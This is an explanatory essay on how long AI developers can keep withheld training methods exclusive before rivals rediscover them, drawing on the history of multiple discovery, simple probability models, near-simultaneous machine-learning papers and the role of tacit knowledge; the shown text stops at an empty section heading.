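# Independent rediscovery and the value of withholding AI methods

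## What AI developers withhold and what counts as independent rediscovery

A withheld method is a technique, recipe or finding that an AI developer uses but does not publish. Independent rediscovery means that a second group reaches the same method without getting it from the developer through a paper, leak, hire, theft or model outputs. The same pattern occurs across science, where it is called multiple discovery. It raises the practical question of how soon someone else will have a method that a developer keeps secret. A method's exclusive period runs from its first discovery until a rival has it by any route.

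The question matters more now that developers publish less. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reported that leading companies had become reluctant to share even their models' architecture or the amount of computation used to build them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) reported that developers increasingly leave such knowledge unpublished for commercial reasons.

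The knowledge is valuable because it can substitute for hardware. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that better methods for language models halved the computation needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. This is a roughly threefold yearly gain in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. Secrets account for only part of such gains, so *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the progress that all developers share from the technology that belongs to one of them.

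### How developers build a language model

A language model is a network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main phases of training. In pre-training, developers run huge quantities of text and other data through the network until it has learned general patterns. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the resulting base model, usually with far less computation.

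Developers use reinforcement learning mostly in post-training, rewarding the model for desirable outputs and penalising it for undesirable ones. In reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, an automatic check determines the reward, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct or whether code passes its unit test (a small program that tests another program). The technique therefore suits mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

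A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate its use with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and interprets every line of the riddle to fit. A model with reasoning first lists some candidates (a pencil, coffee beans, a candle), compares them with the clues and chooses coffee beans. Models that work this way are called reasoning models, and developers usually train them by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. The extra text uses test-time compute, which is computation used when a model answers a question rather than during training.

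Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers distill their own large models into small, cheap ones that imitate them. A competitor can also distill a model it did not build.

### What a developer can hold back

AI developers can withhold some parts of their work and release others. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that researchers can release basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks or easy-to-use tools, and that each helps different people. To assess rediscovery, we need to distinguish five things.

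A developer can withhold the idea behind a method, which may be very short, such as "reward the model for correct answers to sums and let it write at length beforehand". It can also withhold the detailed recipe, which is much longer. The recipe includes the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each training adjustment), the data mixture (the kinds of text and their proportions), and the reward design (what exactly earns a reward, and how to stop the model from earning it by a trick). Finally, a developer can withhold the code that implements the recipe, the weights that training produces, and the fact that the result exists at all.

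Having one of these does not mean having the others. Someone who obtains a model's weights can run that model immediately. A method can be applied to successive generations of models, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that this takes enough computing power, data and engineering talent. For this reason, they exclude weights and raw datasets from their definition of "algorithmic insights", although weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. A company may also publish its weights and keep its recipe secret. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* gives the data mixtures of open-weight developers as an example, but expresses doubt that this secret matters much.

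A method's value has little to do with how hard it is to pass on. Some methods take tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that others can be explained in a brief conversation, and these can be among the most important. For example, the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, is conceptually compact. A method can also exist in code, in internal documents and in its developers' heads at the same time, so securing one copy leaves the others exposed.

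A developer can announce a result while withholding everything else about it, or it can hide the result too. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes systems well ahead of public ones that stay inside companies, including an OpenAI model with gold-medal-level skill in competition mathematics that was still months from release. OpenAI had announced the model's score. Such an announcement is an existence proof, a public result that shows something can be done without showing how. A developer that announces nothing also hides from its rivals that the result is possible, but it gets no credit or customers.

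*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that in the United States, information is a trade secret only if it is not generally known, has economic value because it is not generally known, and is protected by reasonable precautions. Information that outsiders can readily ascertain does not qualify. A method that any competent rival could work out in an afternoon therefore has a weak claim to protection, however much its owner spends on guarding it.

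### How a method reaches a rival

Another developer can obtain a withheld method in seven ways: publication, leak, hiring, theft, distillation, inference from a product's behaviour, and independent rediscovery. Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* uses a similar but shorter list, which includes replication as well as open publication, theft and leaks.

A second group may rediscover a method and publish it, even if the first discoverer did not. People who then learn the method from that group's paper have not rediscovered it themselves. Researchers sometimes defend publishing their own work by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a basis for the decision because it treats the field's behaviour as fixed. They argue that researchers should instead ask what decision they want the whole field to make.

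AI methods can spread through people, either by leaks or when staff change jobs. The twenty experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted put human sources at the top of their concerns, including staff who let something slip at a conference or a party, though this ranking is based on judgement and not on a count of actual leaks. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* observes that efficiency gains now spread mainly through employees who switch companies, but does not measure this. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), non-disclosure agreements and trade-secret law can restrain the disclosure of specific information, but they do not stop researchers from taking tacit expertise and general lessons with them.

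Methods can be stolen by anyone from a dishonest employee to a state intelligence service. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that developers probably neglect the security of methods more than that of weights.

Distillation can help a rival without revealing the method behind the original model. Stanford researchers built a small model, Alpaca, by training Meta's Llama, whose weights are openly available, on answers from an OpenAI model. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) cites the case to show that a closed product can still help its competitors, which is partly why companies forbid such uses in their terms.

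The student learns the teacher's behaviour, and perhaps only part of it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that a student's errors compound over long tasks. If the student departs from the teacher's path with a small probability ε at each step, independently, the chance of at least one departure in T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^T. At ε = 1% and T = 100, this is 63%. A student that has not learned how the teacher recovers from mistakes will then do badly on long tasks, even if it scores close to the teacher on standard tests. Equal test scores are therefore poor evidence that a rival has the same method.

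Outsiders can detect some methods from the product itself, a property Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call observability. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) showed that anyone with a language model of their own could cheaply recover another service's decoding algorithm, the rule for picking each next word from the model's probabilities. Observability varies widely between methods. Outsiders easily notice the concept of a reasoning model, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

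Independent rediscovery is the hardest route to distinguish from the others, because no group works in isolation. Two groups that read the same published papers and arrive at the same method are still independent, since neither received it from the other. A group also remains independent if it knows only that a result is possible, although that knowledge gives it reason to fund the search. A true rumour that names the technique is a leak. A newly hired researcher who doesn't reveal a former employer's recipe but knows which experiments failed there is an intermediate case, which a strict reader would classify as hiring. A rival that reaches equal performance with a different technique ends the first developer's advantage, but this is not rediscovery.

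### Three clocks

Even with the route settled, the length of the delay depends on when counting starts. In a hypothetical case, developer A gets a new training method to work in January. In September, a newspaper reports a rumour of a breakthrough at A. The following January, A demonstrates the resulting model in public but explains nothing. That May, a rival, B, gets the same method to work through its own efforts.

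| Clock starts at | Date | Months until B has the method |
|---|---|---|
| First internal discovery | January, year 1 | 16 |
| First rumour | September, year 1 | 8 |
| Public demonstration | January, year 2 | 4 |

The exclusive period is 16 months, because A could use the method alone for all of that time. Saying that secrecy gave A only four months leaves out the year in which A concealed the result as well as the method. But B may not have needed 16 months to do the work. If it started only when it read the newspaper, the work took eight months at most. The clocks separate how long A was alone from how fast a rival moves once it has a reason to look.

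The possible starting points also differ in how easily outsiders can date them. A public demonstration has a date. The moment of discovery usually comes out later, from the developer's own account, and may stretch from a first promising experiment to a recipe that works every time. The end point is hard to date for the same reason. If B releases its model in July, an outsider who counts from demonstration to release will get six months when the true figure is four. Any comparison between OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and R1, a later model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, depends on which start and end points are chosen.

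### The simplest model of the limit

Rediscovery limits how long a developer can expect to keep a method exclusive through secrecy. Let r be the rediscovery rate, the chance per unit of time that a rival finds the method through its own work, and let l be the combined rate at which the method escapes by all other routes. If both rates are constant and the routes are independent, the chance that the developer is still the only one with the method after time t is e^(−(r + l)t), and the expected exclusive period is 1/(r + l). Even if secrecy reduced l to zero, the expected period would be 1/r.

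With r = 1 and l = 1 per year, the expected exclusive period is 6 months. Perfect security reduces l to zero and extends the period to 12 months. More spending on security can't extend it further, because the rival who ends the period finds the method independently. If a public demonstration triples r to 3, because rivals learn that the result is possible and assign people to work on it, the expected period falls to 4 months even with perfect security. These rates are illustrative, not estimates.

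| Rediscovery rate r (per year) | Other routes l (per year) | Expected exclusive period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 months |
| 1 | 0 | 12 months |
| 3 | 1 | 3 months |
| 3 | 0 | 4 months |
| 0.2 | 1 | 10 months |
| 0.2 | 0 | 5 years |

The last two rows show how much the benefit of perfect security depends on r. Perfect security multiplies the expected period by 1 + l/r. It adds a month for a method that rivals would soon find anyway (r = 3, l = 1) and more than four years for an obscure one (r = 0.2, l = 1). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect real methods to vary about this much. Some confer an advantage for only weeks, they write, and others might remain valuable for years.

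In the model, the 4 months start at the demonstration, provided that no rival has the method by then. A developer with perfect security that stays silent for six months and then demonstrates the method can expect about 7 months alone in total, allowing for the chance that a rival finds it during the silence. These figures are averages, and individual outcomes vary widely. At r = 1 and l = 0, the developer has a 37% chance of still being alone after 12 months, the expected time, and a 14% chance after two years.

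The answer also depends on who counts as a rival. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that publication most helps actors in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a method but not to discover it. For them r is close to zero, so a method can stay secret from them as long as nobody publishes or leaks it. But r may be high for a few well-funded competitors, so a developer can lose exclusivity to one of them while hundreds of weaker groups still lack the method. The formula also treats one method at a time, whereas a developer's lead depends on many, each with its own rates.

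Neither assumption holds exactly. The rediscovery rate probably rises over time as published work accumulates and computing gets cheaper, so very long exclusive periods should be rarer than a constant rate implies. The routes also affect each other, because a leaked hint that falls short of the full method can still shorten a rival's own search. Where that happens, part of r comes from poor security, so better security lowers r as well as l, and the true ceiling is higher than the example's 12 months.

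## The case that withheld methods are soon reinvented

People who think that secrecy buys little time argue that a new method depends on earlier ideas, tools and data. Once these exist and enough capable people are working on a problem, someone will solve it, and often several people will. The leading AI developers read the same papers, train similar networks on similar chips and run into the same obstacles, so if one of them finds a method and keeps it secret, the others still have what they need to find it. Their favourite example is the reasoning model. OpenAI first showed one without publishing a recipe, and DeepSeek published a recipe four months later.

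This argument depends on rivals finding a withheld method within months or perhaps a year, but much of the historical evidence shows only that they find it eventually.

### Simultaneous discovery in science

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the argument its best-known form. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators turn to the problem. He pointed out that many people had come upon this idea on their own, among them Macaulay, Engels and Einstein. He called a discovery that several people make independently a "multiple" and one that is made only once a "singleton".

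The classic evidence is a list of 148 discoveries and inventions made independently by more than one person, which the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published in 1922 in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other. The steamboat shows why such coincidences are unsurprising. Once people had boats and steam engines, someone was very likely to combine them.

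The list also shows how long a second discovery can take. Mendel presented his laws of heredity in 1865, and three botanists found them again in 1900. Saccheri reached a piece of non-Euclidean geometry in 1733, and Lobachevsky worked it out again in 1840. Ogburn and Thomas collected only discoveries made independently more than once, so their list can't show how common such discoveries are. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists like this prove only that several people can have the same idea.

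Merton had made a stronger claim in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his work, quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, when a discovery has only one discoverer, it is usually because other researchers who were on their way to the same result saw it published and turned to something else.

Historical counts of independent rediscoveries should understate how often rivals would find a method that its discoverer never published. Once a group publishes, its rivals have little reason to keep looking, so the record contains only the second discoveries made before news of the first arrived. If the group withholds the method instead, its rivals keep searching and can still find it later.

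Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English natural philosopher, left many of his results unpublished, so his case is a test of how soon withheld work is rediscovered. The essay cites Merton's observation that other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing of his. Cavendish established how electric force weakens with distance in the early 1770s, and Coulomb published the law about 12 years later, in 1785. Cavendish found the relation between voltage and current in 1781, and Ohm published it 46 years later, in 1827. Far more people work on AI today than worked on electricity then, which should make rediscovery much faster, but Cavendish's case supports only the claim that someone else will eventually make the same discovery.

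### Multiple discovery as a matter of chance

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a simple mathematical model of multiples. He pictured 1,000 blindfolded people, each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Some people get an apple to themselves, some reach for the same apple as someone else, and many apples go untouched.

The Poisson distribution describes this situation. Let λ be the average number of groups that find each findable discovery, meaning each discovery that current knowledge puts within reach. The probability that exactly k groups find a particular one is

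P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

With λ = 1, the probability that nobody makes a given discovery is e^(−1), or 37%. The probability that exactly one group makes it is also 37%, and the probability that two or more do is 26%. So 63% of the findable discoveries are made, and two or more groups make 0.264/0.632, or 42%, of those.

Price compared these predictions with a tally of 264 multiples that Merton had reported in 1961.

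| Groups that find it | Model's prediction per 1,000 findable discoveries (λ = 1) | Merton's tally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | unknown |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

The match is close for two, three and four groups. Merton found more cases with six or more discoverers than the model predicts, perhaps because some problems attract unusually many people. In *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his papers, the psychologist Simonton reports that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in both Merton's counts and those of Ogburn and Thomas. In a later study of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, he compared three explanations: chance, individual genius, and the zeitgeist, the idea that the state of the culture brings a discovery about. Chance explained the data best, followed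 by the zeitgeist.

This gives mixed support to the idea that discoveries are inevitable. With λ = 1, more than a third of the discoveries within reach are never made. Simonton likewise concluded from the data that a large proportion of potential discoveries fail altogether, so progress is "to a large measure indeterminate".

In this model, a developer with a secret method faces a 63% chance that at least one other group finds it when λ = 1, compared with the 42% chance that a given discovery is a multiple. The developer's figure is higher because multiples have more discoverers than singletons, so a randomly chosen discoverer is more likely to share a discovery than a randomly chosen discovery is to be a multiple. The general formula for the developer's risk is 1 − e^(−λ), which gives 39% at λ = 0.5 and 86% at λ = 2. Whether rivals will soon reinvent a withheld AI method thus depends largely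 on how many capable groups are looking for it and how hard it is to find.

The chance of rediscovery also depends on time, which the formula leaves out. λ includes only the groups that succeed before the search ends, usually with publication. If rivals rediscover a method at a constant rate r, λ for the rivals alone is rt after t years of secrecy. Even an obscure method is likely to be rediscovered if its owner keeps it secret long enough and people keep looking.

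Historical data give only a rough estimate of λ. The counts in the table's first two rows are unknown, so λ must be estimated from the ratio of larger to smaller multiples. The model predicts λ/3 triplets for every doublet, and Merton's 51 triplets and 179 doublets imply a λ of about 0.85. But Simonton warns that historians may have missed many multiples, especially those with few discoverers. If they missed half of the doublets and none of the triplets, λ would be about 0.43, and the share of multiples among discoveries made would fall from 37% to 20%.

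### Near-simultaneous papers in machine learning

Discoveries can be dated more precisely in machine learning, because researchers usually post their papers online as soon as they finish them. Five cases show how close together independent discoveries can be.

Variational autoencoders are networks that compress data into a small set of numbers and generate new examples from such numbers. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam developed them at about the same time as Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra at Google DeepMind. Both groups found the same way to train a network that includes a random sampling step.

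Another problem was how to train a network that chooses between discrete options, such as words. Chris Maddison, Andriy Mnih and Yee Whye Teh replaced the discrete choice with a smooth approximation they called the Concrete distribution. Eric Jang, Shixiang Gu and Ben Poole proposed the same distribution under the name Gumbel-softmax.

In 2022, three groups found closely related ways to train image generators, all of which teach a network to move random noise gradually towards realistic data. Xingchao Liu and colleagues called theirs rectified flow, Michael Albergo and Eric Vanden-Eijnden called theirs stochastic interpolants, and Yaron Lipman and colleagues called theirs flow matching.

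Position interpolation lets a language model handle longer texts than it was trained on by scaling down the numbers that mark each word's position so that they fit the range used in training. A hobbyist known as kaiokendev described the method online a few days before researchers at Meta posted their paper on it, in which they acknowledged the hobbyist's work.

The most recent case involves attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate each word to earlier ones. Comparing every pair of words in a long text takes a lot of computation, so DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, each devised a method that selects only the most relevant blocks of text.

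| Method | First public version | Later version or versions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoders | 20 December 2013 (Kingma and Welling) | 16 January 2014 (Rezende and colleagues) | 27 days |
| Concrete distribution, Gumbel-softmax | 2 November 2016 (Maddison and colleagues) | 3 November 2016 (Jang and colleagues) | 1 day |
| Rectified flow, stochastic interpolants, flow matching | 7 September 2022 (Liu and colleagues) | 30 September (Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden) and 6 October 2022 (Lipman and colleagues) | 23 and 29 days |
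| Position interpolation | June 2023 (kaiokendev) | 27 June 2023 (Meta) | a few days |
| Block-sparse attention | 16 February 2025 (DeepSeek) | 18 February 2025 (Moonshot) | 2 days |

These cases are good evidence that separate groups can find the same AI method at nearly the same time. In each, the later group had almost certainly done most of its work before the first paper appeared. The hobbyist's success also shows that many people outside the large companies could rediscover a method that needs little computing power.

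But the gaps are between publications, and the gaps between discoveries may have been longer. Moonshot was already using its method in its chatbot, Kimi, according to its paper, so it had the method for some time before either company published. A group with nearly finished work has a strong reason to post it quickly once it sees a competing paper, which brings the publication dates closer together. Five striking pairs, from a field that produces many thousands of papers a year, are also weak evidence about the average method.

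The pairs also concern ideas that fit into a paper. A detailed training recipe involves many more choices, and two developers are much less likely to make all the same ones. A rival may rediscover the idea quickly and then spend months getting it to work at scale.

### What people in the industry have claimed

In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that for disruptive technologies "moats created by closed source are temporary" (in English translation). He said that OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up, and that the lasting advantage was a team's accumulated know-how and culture. Liang had an interest in saying so, since DeepSeek publishes its work and uses this openness to attract researchers.

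A leaked memo by a Google researcher, which the newsletter SemiAnalysis published in May 2023, had made a similar claim about the whole industry. In the memo, titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", the researcher wrote that Google had "no secret sauce". Most of the memo's evidence concerns routes other than reinvention, though people often cite it as evidence for reinvention. The researcher described how hobbyists quickly improved Meta's Llama model after its weights leaked, and warned that Google's researchers were regularly leaving for other companies and taking their knowledge with them. If the memo was right, a withheld method stays exclusive only for a short time, but better security could lengthen that time.

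Some Chinese researchers and investors have estimated how quickly followers catch up. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek*, translated a summary of a closed-door discussion that the investment firm Shixiang held with dozens of people on 26 January 2025, six days after DeepSeek released R1. According to the summary, followers need about a tenth of the computing power that pioneers do, because pioneers also run the experiments that fail. The summary also gives China's lag behind the United States as three to nine months, whereas outsiders had assumed two years.

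The summary gives no calculation for either figure. The participants considered reasoning models relatively easy to match, partly because the underlying architecture had changed little. They thought it was harder to catch up from scratch with a closed developer's general language models or with models that also handle images. A follower that already has a strong base model may need to rediscover only one step, whereas a newcomer has to work out every step.

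### Two proofs on the same day

AI itself may now be making simultaneous discovery more common. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes how, in 2026, two teams used the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, to work on the same problem in unclonable encryption, a topic in quantum cryptography. Unclonable encryption stores a message in a quantum state so that nobody can split it into two copies that both reveal the message once the key is known. Earlier schemes were either inefficient or secure only under certain assumptions.

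Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, had heard the question at the same talk in Berkeley earlier that month. Ragavan had tried to solve it a couple of years before and failed. This time he had the model work in two-hour stretches, checking its progress after each and redirecting it when necessary. Sahai worked with Prabhanjan Ananth of UC Santa Barbara and used a system built at UCLA to help AI models propose and criticise solutions. Both teams credited the model with the core ideas. Ragavan submitted his paper about two weeks after he started, 3 hours and 18 minutes after Ananth and Sahai submitted theirs.

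Neither team received the method from the other, so the case counts as independent rediscovery. But both teams got the question from the same talk and the main ideas from the same model. The construction the model first proposed to Ananth and Sahai was also essentially one that Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa and her collaborators had published earlier that year. The new contribution was the proof that the construction had the stronger security researchers wanted. No independent reviewers had yet checked either paper, although Broadbent and another specialist found the results convincing.

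A shared tool can make it more likely that a problem solved by one team is also solved by others. Suppose ten teams each have a 10% chance of solving a problem. If their chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and 41% of the problems that anyone solves have more than one solver. Now suppose that all ten rely entirely on one model, which can solve 10% of such problems and always succeeds on those. Each team's chance is still 10%, but every solved problem now has ten solvers, though the teams together solve far fewer problems. Real teams fall somewhere between these extremes, since they use models differently and contribute ideas of their own.

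A developer that finds a method with a widely available model should therefore expect others to find it with the same model. Ananth told Scientific American that he had been preparing himself for an overlap with his own result because everybody has access to the tool. The argument is weaker for a developer that makes its discoveries with an unreleased model, because its rivals don't have that model. It is also weaker for training methods that need expensive experiments. Someone has to train a large model to learn whether a training recipe works on one, whereas a mathematician can check a proof by reading it.

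### How often people find the same thing twice

Broader surveys, several of which Clancy reviews, find far fewer multiple discoveries than the famous examples suggest. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics whether someone had beaten them to a result. Of those who answered, 63% said this had happened at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If the average project was half finished, about 2.5% of projects would eventually be beaten to publication.

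Hill and Stein found a similar figure with better data. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and usually deposit their models in a shared databank, which keeps the models confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see which teams had worked on the same protein without waiting for their papers. They found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer between 1999 and 2017. The rate was much lower for US patents, where about 0.02% of successful applications led to a formal dispute over who had made the invention first.

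Clancy calculates that if an idea's first discoverer abandons it, and the chance that someone else publishes it stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have done so after 20 years. Treating 2–3% a year as a constant rediscovery rate gives an expected exclusive period of 33 to 50 years, far longer than the few months that the case for rapid reinvention requires.

However, the average idea is a poor guide to the most valuable AI methods. Most papers and patents concern narrow questions that few people care about, whereas several rich companies are trying to make language models reason better or train more cheaply. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. So the case for quick reinvention is strongest for methods whose importance is obvious in advance, and weaker for tricks that nobody else thinks are worth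 trying.

The argument also assumes that the leading groups continue to share their prerequisites. Clancy reports that when the First World War cut scientists in the Allied countries off from those in the Central Powers, citations between the two sides fell by 85% relative to their earlier share, and the subjects of their papers drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years before he learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such questions. AI companies are much less isolated than wartime scientists, but this history gives some support to the objection that secrecy itself slows rediscovery.

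### Problems of testing and counting

Merton's claim that all discoveries are in principle multiples is hard to test. If a second discoverer turns up, the discovery was a multiple, and if none does, Merton can reply that publication stopped the others from finishing. A historical record could count against the claim only if it showed what the other researchers would have done without the publication. A claim with a time limit, such as "rivals find most withheld methods within a year", would be easier to refute, but testing it would require a list of withheld methods and the dates when each developer found them.

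No complete list of withheld methods exists, and any attempt to compile one would miss the most important cases, the methods that no one else found and the developer never revealed. Outsiders usually learn about a withheld method when a rival publishes it, a former employee talks or the developer reveals it. We know of Cavendish's unpublished results because his notes survived and later scientists read them. A sample of known secrets therefore overrepresents those that rivals rediscovered.

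It is also often unclear whether two groups have found the same thing. Ogburn and Thomas left the circulation of the blood off their list because they judged the contributions of Cesalpino in 1571 and Harvey in 1616 to be too different. The attention methods of DeepSeek and Moonshot are similarly hard to classify. Both select blocks of text, but DeepSeek's method combines the selected blocks with compressed summaries of the text and a window of recent words, while Moonshot's uses the selection alone. They count as a multiple discovery if the method is defined as "attend only to selected blocks", but not if the full designs are compared, so broad definitions make rediscovery look common. For a developer that wants to protect a lead, the useful test is whether the rival's version brings the same gain in performance or cost.

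Merton himself thought the inevitability of a discovery depended on how many people were working on it. Historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed, so they can't say how many competent people it takes to make a solution likely. He warned that if funders cut the number of groups on a problem, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time. His warning applies to methods that only the largest AI companies can afford to test. If each rival independently has a 20% chance of finding such a method within a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89% with ten rivals and 49% with three.

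## The case that withholding buys real time

People who think withholding works argue that a rival working alone will usually need much longer than a few months to rediscover a method, though they rarely claim it can stay secret forever. They think the details that make a method work are hard to find, experts never write down much of their skill, and secrecy deprives rivals of ideas they would otherwise build on. They also point to the high value insiders put on the secrets.

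### Simple ideas that are hard to find

In November 2023, The Information reported that OpenAI had made a breakthrough with Q*, a model that could solve mathematical problems it had not seen before, as Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q* project* recounts. OpenAI did not explain the project, so outsiders tried to guess the method. Press reports later connected Q* with OpenAI's reasoning models.

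Participants in *Possible OpenAI’s Q\* breakthrough and DeepMind’s AlphaGo-type systems plus LLMs*, an online discussion from that month, passed on several guesses about what Q\* was. One guess, based on the name, was Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how good each possible action is, perhaps combined with A\*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path. Another was a tree search like the one in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which explores many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. One participant expected other companies to catch up soon if Q\* was only a simple application of reinforcement learning to language models.

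The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied that a simple method can still be hard to reinvent. Everyone who used language models knew that picking the most likely next word each time was a crude way to get answers, and people had discussed better ways since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. Researchers had also spent years trying to apply reinforcement learning to such models, but their published results had improved only slowly. The general idea had been available for years without producing a breakthrough, and Gwern thought the valuable secret was the particular variant that keeps improving when others break down or level off.

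This difficulty is easy to miss in hindsight. Gwern's example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which learned by expert iteration. The program searches for better moves than it would choose at first sight, trains itself to choose those moves immediately, and then searches again from that higher level of play. After DeepMind made this work, people found a dozen earlier papers that supposedly made it obvious. Gwern expected the same reaction to Q*, even if the secret turned out to be a small change to one equation.

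He also cited AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's saying that "neural nets want to work". A network with a serious mistake in its design or code often still learns something, so its developers may spend a long time improving a version that can never succeed.

Suppose a recipe involves ten choices with two options each, which makes 1,024 combinations, and each experiment takes a day. If every correct choice visibly improves the result, a team needs only eleven experiments, one as a starting point and one to test each choice. If the improvement appears only when all ten choices are right, the team needs about 512 experiments on average, or 17 months. Gwern's argument implies that AI recipes often resemble the second case, even when the finished recipe is short.

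Rivals have some idea where to look, however, and in 2023 several were already looking in the same area. The same discussion quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, saying that the company's upcoming Gemini model would combine strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with those of language models. It also quotes a commentator who pointed to many recent academic papers that combined language models with some kind of search. When DeepSeek later published its recipe for R1, it reported that its own attempts at tree search had failed, so the popular guesses may have sent some people in the wrong direction. But the recipe that worked was simpler than most of the guesses, which left rivals with fewer details to find.

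By January 2025 Gwern had much less faith in secrecy. When someone discussing his views asked whether other companies would replicate OpenAI's o1, hire away OpenAI's staff or spy on the company, he answered, "The secrets cannot be kept". He noted that dozens of papers claimed to have explained o1, although he thought perhaps only DeepSeek had really reproduced it. He now expected OpenAI's advantage to come from computing power, since rivals who know a method still need the hardware to use it on a large scale.

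His view had partly changed. In 2023 he had said how fast others followed would depend on how much OpenAI leaked or published, and in 2025 he took leaks for granted. His estimate of one real success among dozens of claimed ones also suggests the method was hard for most groups. But one success is enough to end the exclusive period for a developer worried about its strongest competitor.

### Know-how that people cannot write down

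The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know how to do but cannot fully put into words. Cyclists can keep their balance, for example, but a beginner cannot learn to do so just by reading their explanation. If AI methods depend on such knowledge, a rival may understand the idea behind a method and still take a long time to make it work.

Harry Collins's sociological study *The TEA Set* (1974) followed groups trying to build a TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory developed the laser in the late 1960s and kept it secret until 1970, when it released brief details. Collins found no group that had succeeded using published articles alone. The successful groups had all been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser, and even this did not guarantee success. For example, the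 wires between the capacitors and the electrodes had to be short, and someone who did not know this could follow the circuit diagram correctly and still build a laser that failed.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi extended the argument to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed American weapons designers, who stressed the judgement that a newcomer acquires by working with experienced colleagues. The early bomb programmes also supported the argument. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 but did not test its copy until 1949. Britain employed scientists who had worked on the American bomb and still needed more than five years, from its January 1947 decision to build a bomb to its first test in October 1952. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded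 that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have to partly reinvent the weapons.

Lack of know-how explains only part of those delays, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium. An American experiment also suggests that know-how is less of a barrier. From 1964 to 1967, the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design. They did not have to build it, so the experiment did not test manufacturing skills.

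Training a large language model also calls for judgement that is hard to put in a paper. Engineers have to decide whether a sudden rise in the error is harmless or the start of a collapse, and whether a trick that helps a small model will still help a large one. But software, unlike a laser, can be copied with its exact settings, including those whose importance its developers never noticed, so a thief may obtain details that a reader of the paper would miss. Most of Collins's laser builders were also making their first TEA laser, whereas the leading AI rivals have teams that have trained many large models and may need to learn little more to use a method they rediscover.

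Tacit knowledge also supports withholding less than it seems to. If rivals can't use a method even after reading a full account of it, the developer loses little by publishing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, holds a similar position. Withholding delays rivals most when a method is hard to find but easy to use once explained. The length of the wires in the TEA laser was such a detail, because a single sentence could have conveyed it.

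### Secrecy and the supply of published ideas

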